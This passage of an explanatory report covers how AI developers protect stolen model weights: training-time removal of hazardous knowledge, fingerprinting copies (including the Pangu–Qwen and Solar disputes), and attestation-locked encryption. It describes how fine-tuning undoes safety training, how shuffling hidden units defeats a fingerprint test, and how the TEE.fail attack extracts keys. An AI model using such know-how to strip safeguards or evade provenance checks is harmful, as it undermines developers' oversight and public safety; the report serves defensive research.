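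A filter also leaves the developer with a collection of the texts it removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish theirs. If a developer keeps such a collection on the same network as the weights, a thief can take both and avoid most of the work of finding examples. Deleting the collection or storing it elsewhere would be safer.

### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

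Filters make many mistakes. When O'Brien and colleagues set their small filtering model to catch 98 per cent of the hazardous texts, more than half of the texts it flagged were harmless. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) proposed letting a model learn from all the data while confining the unwanted knowledge to one removable region of the model.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method. The developer reserves a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject. Texts known to be about that subject change only the reserved weights. For texts known to be harmless, the developer switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unclassified texts can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

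The method can tolerate some sorting errors. Once the reserved weights hold some biology knowledge, training on more biology texts mostly changes those weights, even when the filter missed those texts.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model to the level of one that had never lost that knowledge, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU. The attacker also needed 92 million tokens after strict filtering, but the filtering removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment too. The new method needed about 6 per cent more compute to reach the same general ability.

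This model was 11,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. In other tests, less knowledge leaked into the ordinary weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That trend is encouraging, but extending it to trillions of parameters would be rash.

Both methods require training a model from scratch, but REX, introduced in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), starts from a finished one. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. REX adds new experts and trains them on hazardous texts, while training the old experts on ordinary texts to work without the new ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a little unlearning to clean up what is left.

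Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models, including one with 35 billion parameters. Deleting that model's new experts cut its WMDP biology score by 48 points and changed its general-knowledge score by less than 3 points. Further training on 250 million tokens raised the biology score from 32 to 43 per cent, compared with a rise from 44 to 78 per cent for the best of nine unlearning methods.

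These figures are little guide to how well the model would resist tampering by a thief, however. In the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe, the developer leaves the extra experts attached during the further training, so they can absorb new hazardous knowledge, and deletes them afterwards. A thief who fine-tunes the public model has no reason to do this. The further training was also ordinary, with no deliberate attempt to restore the hazardous knowledge.

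### Which version the thief takes

Most of this research concerns open-weight models, where everyone gets the same file. A developer that keeps its weights secret usually has many files, and a thief will prefer the most useful one, which may be an internal version without safeguards or a checkpoint from before the developer added them. TAR and SEAM protect only the versions to which the developer applied them. REX has the same weakness as unlearning in advance, because the developer keeps a full model for approved users. The developer could at least store the removed experts on separate, better guarded machines, so that a thief would have to break in twice.

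Filtering is better in this respect, because every checkpoint of a filtered model lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest a way to serve virologists without a second model. The developer can give only trusted users' copies access to a database of the missing material. This makes use of the in-prompt weakness, since a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. Someone who steals only the weights gets a model without that information. Virologists might find this clumsier than using a model trained on the material.

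It is hard to say how well today's frontier models are protected. Several leading developers have said they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how well this worked. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found no public sign that leading open-weight developers rigorously test what their models can do with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning tests of this kind before release.

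These tests would also be valuable after a theft. The developer still has the model and can try to restore its dangerous abilities. If this takes an afternoon, the authorities should assume that the thief can already do it. A month of failed attempts by a skilled team would give the authorities some evidence of how much time is left, although a thief may be more patient or inventive.

None of these methods protects the developer's revenue. A rival company that steals a model to sell programming help doesn't need the model to know about viruses. The company can use the model's other abilities immediately, and most of its customers will never notice what is missing.

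### The price for honest users

A safeguard makes the model worse for honest users every day, but it helps only if someone steals the model. Kuo and colleagues' model refused 2.4 per cent of harmless requests with TAR and 0.1 per cent without it. The loss of general knowledge is worse. A developer whose model's general-knowledge score fell from 68 to 47 per cent would probably lose its customers to competitors that don't use such a safeguard.

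If the computing for a training run costs $200 million, filtering at 1 per cent would add $2 million, and Shilov and colleagues' method would add about $12 million. Both costs are small compared with the harm that a stolen model could do. The people most disadvantaged are researchers who need the missing knowledge for medicine or defence, though some of them could use the database.

### How much delay is worth

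Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can at best make tampering burdensome. Supporters of these methods can fairly reply that a delay is often enough. If a stolen model is good at hacking, every extra week lets software owners fix more flaws.

But the delay has to be long enough to matter. The English hospitals hit by WannaCry had had weeks to install the patch, so a safeguard that holds for 17 hours would not have helped them. Making an attacker run more training steps will not add weeks of delay, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, as O'Brien and colleagues concede. A shortage of good training examples might cause a longer delay, at least for a criminal group with no biologists, but a state that steals a model for a weapons programme presumably has its own experts and texts.

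A delay also lasts only until one holder restores a blocked ability and shares the result, after which the others need no skill to get it. The more holders a stolen model has, the sooner one of them is likely to succeed. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

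## Experiments: recognising a stolen model and tying it to hardware

A thief who retrains a stolen model to remove its safeguards also changes its weights, which makes it harder to prove that the model is a copy. An unaltered copy is easy to recognise because it has the same hash as the original. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and two different files practically never share one. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash.

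Owners therefore need a fingerprint that survives such changes. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a fingerprint should match models derived from the original but not unrelated models, even those with the same architecture (the arrangement of layers). Natural fingerprints arise unintentionally during training. Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt.

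### Natural fingerprints

Training starts from random weights, and traces of them remain in the finished model. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, trained four small models from two sets of starting weights on two sets of text. His test matched models that shared starting weights, even when their training text differed, but not models that shared only the text. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a fingerprint based on such traces identified a model's origin at every saved stage of training, with p-values below 0.01. A p-value here is the chance that two unrelated models would look at least this similar.

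A test might falsely match two independently trained models if they started from the same random weights. Software generates these weights from a seed number, and many programmers habitually choose 42. Two developers who used the same software, architecture and seed would start from identical weights. This is unlikely for large models, whose designs usually differ, but a court should ask for the seed.

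Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test with exact p-values. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, which each do a small part of the calculation. Their order doesn't matter, so anyone can shuffle them without changing the model's answers. If two models are unrelated, unit 17 in one should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles unit 900. The tester measures how similar the models are, shuffles one model's units many times and measures again after each shuffle. Ignoring ties,

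p = (1 + number of shuffles that look more similar than the original order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles looks more similar, p is 1 in 1,000. A faster version of the test can produce much smaller p-values.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model that had received 750 billion tokens of further training. Their test also confirmed that Miqu, the model that leaked from Mistral's customer, derives from Llama 2.

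Most of those 69 pairs were siblings, meaning that both models came from Llama 2 and neither came from the other. A developer who built its model on an open-weight one therefore has to prove more than that the suspect model shares the same base. The match between Miqu and Llama 2 would not have shown that Mistral owned Miqu, since thousands of other people had fine-tuned Llama 2.

A thief can defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units, with no downside. Zhu and colleagues' second test first matches units that respond similarly to the same text. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its scores behaved like p-values across 141 pairs of unrelated models and were almost zero for every related pair tested. It worked even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in a smaller model.

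Other tests compare two models' activations on the same text. These tests are more likely to give false matches, because models trained on similar text can process it similarly. Zhang found that one such method, REEF, gave scores above 0.8 for some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are unrelated.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the pattern in a model's activations when it refuses a request as a fingerprint. The fingerprint survived fine-tuning, merging with other models and quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. It was vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. This is a serious weakness for recognising stolen models, because a criminal will probably remove the refusals first.

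### Planted fingerprints and false matches

To compare weights, the owner needs the suspect model's file, which a company that offers a model over the internet won't hand over voluntarily. The owner can still send questions to the service, but ordinary answers are weak evidence because, as *Stemma* (2026) points out, they may change with the prompt, the settings or further training. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some methods choose the most similar model from a list. Such a method will identify the wrong source if the real one is not on the list.

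It is better evidence if a suspect model gives an answer that the original's developers had kept secret. Zhang describes how the developers of MiniCPM, a Chinese model that can read images, exposed a copy called Llama3-V. MiniCPM had learned to read rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and Llama3-V gave the same readings.

Suppose a developer has planted three prompts, and an unrelated model would give each secret answer with probability 1 in 1,000. If the three results are independent, the chance that an unrelated model gives all three answers is

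(1/1,000)³ = 1 in 1 billion

Prompts that resemble one another are not independent. For example, all three secret answers might be names from the same obscure novel, which was also in the unrelated model's training data. If that model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the first answer and, having given it, an even chance of giving each of the others, the probability that it gives all three is 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 4,000. The developer could also mislead a court by trying many prompts and mentioning only the successes.

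| How the developer runs the test | Chance that an unrelated model passes |
|---|---|
| Three independent prompts, all must match | 1 in 1 billion |
| Three related prompts, all must match | 1 in 4,000 |
| 100 independent prompts, at least three must match | About 1 in 6,650 |

The 1 in 4,000 chance of a false match is for a single model, so the risk grows if the developer tests many services. If it tries the three related prompts on 1,000 unrelated models, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one will pass. With the independent prompts, that chance is about 1 in a million.

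The developer also needs evidence for the figure of 1 in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher, it would need about 3,000 independent trials on unrelated models without a single match. Random strings of letters and digits make chance matches much rarer, but a company that screens its users' prompts can easily spot and block these strings.

### What survives alteration and distillation

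Planted fingerprints have a mixed record. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), they survived quantization, and most survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, or on medical conversations. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), only two of the six methods it compared, including its own, appear to have survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. Researchers who propose a method also tend to choose the tests, so an owner should probably trust results from rival groups more.

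Distillation is harder to detect, because the new model has its own weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, so their test doesn't help an owner whose model has been distilled. In *The Shape of Ownership*, five earlier planted fingerprints failed in every distillation test. The paper's own method ties the fingerprint to a subject instead of a few odd prompts. A student model trained on 1,000 of the teacher's answers was identifiable when just 50 of them concerned that subject.

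This could help against the campaigns that Anthropic described, since a lab that collects millions of answers will probably cover many subjects. However, the experiment used a model with only 3 billion parameters. A match also would not prove that the lab had used false accounts, because it could have picked up the fingerprint by accident if it trained on enough of the AI answers that people publish online.

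### What a court would need

A court given only a list of prompts and matching answers could not rule out that the developer had invented the test afterwards. Someone who can query a model freely can search for strange prompts that happen to produce a chosen answer. Before releasing the model, the developer should therefore deposit the prompts and answers with an independent party or publish a dated hash of the list. The developer should also fix the number of prompts and the passing score in advance.

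The prompts also have to stay secret. Once the developer uses a prompt against one holder, that holder can block it and warn others. A developer who has planted 100 prompts and reveals three in each case could act against 33 holders.

US federal judges often ask whether other experts have tested a method and how often it is wrong. A sensible procedure would be to use the secret prompts to justify an inspection order, then have an independent expert compare the weights. The expert would also have to show that the service runs the inspected file, for example by running the file and comparing its answers with the service's.

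Even a perfect match proves only where the model came from. The holder may have a licence, or may have bought the model in good faith from someone who claimed to own it. The developer still needs contracts, access logs or witnesses to prove that the transfer was illicit.

### Pangu and Qwen

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had published the model days earlier as its own work. The accusation rested mainly on a natural fingerprint described in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025).

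They looked at the weights for attention, the part of each layer that relates words to one another. Attention uses four kinds of weight matrix, or table of numbers. For each kind, they calculated how widely the weights varied within each layer, which gave four lists of 48 numbers per model. The correlations between Pangu's lists and Qwen's ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, where 1 would mean the lists rose and fell in exact proportion. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

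*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Huawei's code also contained a 2024 copyright notice naming the Qwen team. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists a report that a former employee claimed Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model (*Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, The Star, 2025). The lab said it had followed open-source licences and marked the code it reused. Code reuse could reasonably explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse published code without using the model's weights, but it does not explain the correlations.

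Critics on Chinese forums reasonably replied that the variation in weights was not enough to establish copying. HonestAGI's main comparison covered 12 models, or 66 pairs. Even if the 65 pairs other than the suspected match were all unrelated and none had scored as high, the comparison would only show that a false-match rate above about 4.5 per cent was unlikely. Some of those pairs were related, which left fewer for testing how often unrelated models match.

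*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later tested the measure on more than 110 pairs of models. Models built from the same base scored high, as HonestAGI had claimed. But scores for unrelated models overlapped substantially with scores for models of different sizes from the same series, which makes a high score less conclusive.

Zhang's analysis of Pangu is much stronger evidence. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token it knows, and Pangu and Qwen share 101,486 tokens. Zhang calculated the rotation that best aligned the two models' rows. For unrelated models this should be a random rotation, but if one model came from the other, it may be little more than a reordering of the columns. A score T measures how close it is to a reordering, up to a maximum of n, the number of columns. The approximate upper limit on the p-value is

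p ≈ n! × e^(−T²/2)

where n! is the number of possible reorderings. Both models have 5,120 columns, so T has to pass about 280 before the result means anything. It was 3,862, which gives a p-value of about 10^−3,222,373. The test found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have similar architectures but separate origins.

Zhang warns that rounding errors could make the true p-value much larger than the reported one, though still tiny. A p-value that small rules out coincidence but not a mistake in the analysis. Other researchers can check for mistakes because both models are public, and Zhang says his test takes less than an hour on an ordinary PC. The test doesn't show which model came first, so Zhang relied on the release dates, which were about nine months apart. He concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights.

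The dispute never reached a public ruling. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remained, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Alibaba had not commented when zhangxinyue's article appeared. It had little reason to sue, because its licence lets anyone adapt Qwen2.5-14B and publish the result if they keep the required notices. The main harm to Huawei was probably to its reputation. DIGITIMES recalled the affair the next year, when the head of the Pangu models left Huawei.

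### Training records as a defence

A similar accusation in South Korea ended within a week. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. According to KoreaTechDesk, he had found a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the numbers passing through a model.

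Cosine similarity is misleading here because LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and are mostly positive. For example, the lists (1, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1) have a cosine similarity of 98 per cent but a correlation of −0.65, which means that higher values in one tend to match lower values in the other. *solar vs glm*, a technical analysis of the dispute, concludes that LayerNorm weights alone cannot settle whether one model derives from another.

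The day after it was accused of plagiarism, Upstage held a public session and disclosed the model's entire training record, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, reports that the dispute ended with technical verification and a public apology. Training records are useful evidence because an honest developer creates them anyway, while a thief would have to forge months of consistent logs and checkpoints. A court could order a defendant to hand over these records and draw inferences if the company had none.

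### Weights that only approved chips can read

A developer can restrict a model to approved chips by encrypting the weights and keeping the key on its own server. When a customer starts the model, the chip sends a signed report identifying itself and the software it is running, a step called attestation. The server checks the report and sends the key in a form that only this chip can open. The chip then decrypts the weights in protected memory.

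Someone who copies the encrypted file gets only useless data. This would be valuable at an outside host such as Fireworks, where intruders reached customers' unfinished models. The developer can also refuse to send the key again to a customer who has broken the licence, which comes close to recalling the model. This works only if the chip regularly erases the key and has to request a new one.

Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered protected computing since the H100, and cloud companies rent them out. It is less clear how much leading developers use this feature for their best models. In 2024 OpenAI called for chips that would keep weights encrypted until they are used, and in 2025 Anthropic published research on a similar design.

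The protection ends if anyone obtains the decrypted file, because it runs on any suitable chip without contacting the developer's server. Developers may keep decrypted copies for training and testing, and a well-informed thief will look for those. An intruder who controls the key server can also approve his own machine.

A holder with an approved machine in his own building can also attack the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems and could make an unprotected Nvidia chip appear protected. A developer that believed the chip was protected might send its key to a machine that doesn't protect the weights. Locked data centres with guards make this attack harder, but the guards don't help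 if they work for a hostile buyer.

Another proposal is to build chips that block any model without an approved signature, much as game consoles block unapproved games. Unlike encryption, this could stop someone who already has the decrypted weights from running them. But the chip would have to distinguish models from the other calculations people run on it. Nobody sells data-centre chips with this restriction, and the millions already in use would not have it.

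### Permission for every use

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, propose a format called OML, for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download an OML model and run it on his own machine, but it would work properly only with the owner's permission for each question. The permission is a code

permission = σ(h(question), owner's secret key)

where h turns the question into a short identifier and σ combines that with the key. If h is a hash, the user can send the identifier to the owner without revealing the question. The owner sends back the code, perhaps for a fee, and the user enters it with the question. A code for one question would not work for another.

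The model has to answer almost as well and as quickly as the original when the code is valid, and give useless answers when it isn't. The hardest requirement is to stop someone who has the whole file and many valid codes from building an unlocked version. They could delete a check that was a separate piece of software, so the developer has to build the check into the model's own calculations, where it may still be vulnerable to the tampering that defeats other safeguards.

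Cheng and colleagues present OML mainly as a goal and call for more research on how to achieve it. The Sentient Foundation, which employs several of them, has released software called OML 1.0, but it plants fingerprints in the model instead of locking it. The owner has to catch unauthorised use afterwards and might then keep a deposit that the user had paid, but someone who stole the model would not have paid one. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protections for image and video models, also finds a shortage of methods that prevent misuse and no standard way of testing them.

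The developer has to make an OML model from an ordinary, unlocked version, so OML would also offer little protection if someone stole the unlocked version. The developer could destroy that version afterwards, but would then have trouble improving the model.

### Public services and private copies

Fingerprints help most against a taker who offers the model to customers, because the owner can query the service like anyone else. Suppose four of every ten takers offer the model publicly and the rest use it privately. A test that identifies 90 per cent of the public copies and none of the private ones would identify 36 per cent of takers. That would improve deterrence considerably if the chance of punishment was previously close to zero.

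Takers may respond by keeping their copies private. That would lower the 36 per cent, but they would also lose the revenue from selling access, which wouldn't matter to a criminal group or an intelligence service that never meant to sell it. Finding a private copy still takes an informant, a seized computer or a careless employee, and the fingerprint is useful only once the copy has been found.

Once a thief has a file, the developer can no longer encrypt it or plant a secret answer in it. Natural fingerprints do not have to be added before the theft, so a developer that took no precautions can still prove its case if it has kept the original weights and can show when it made them.
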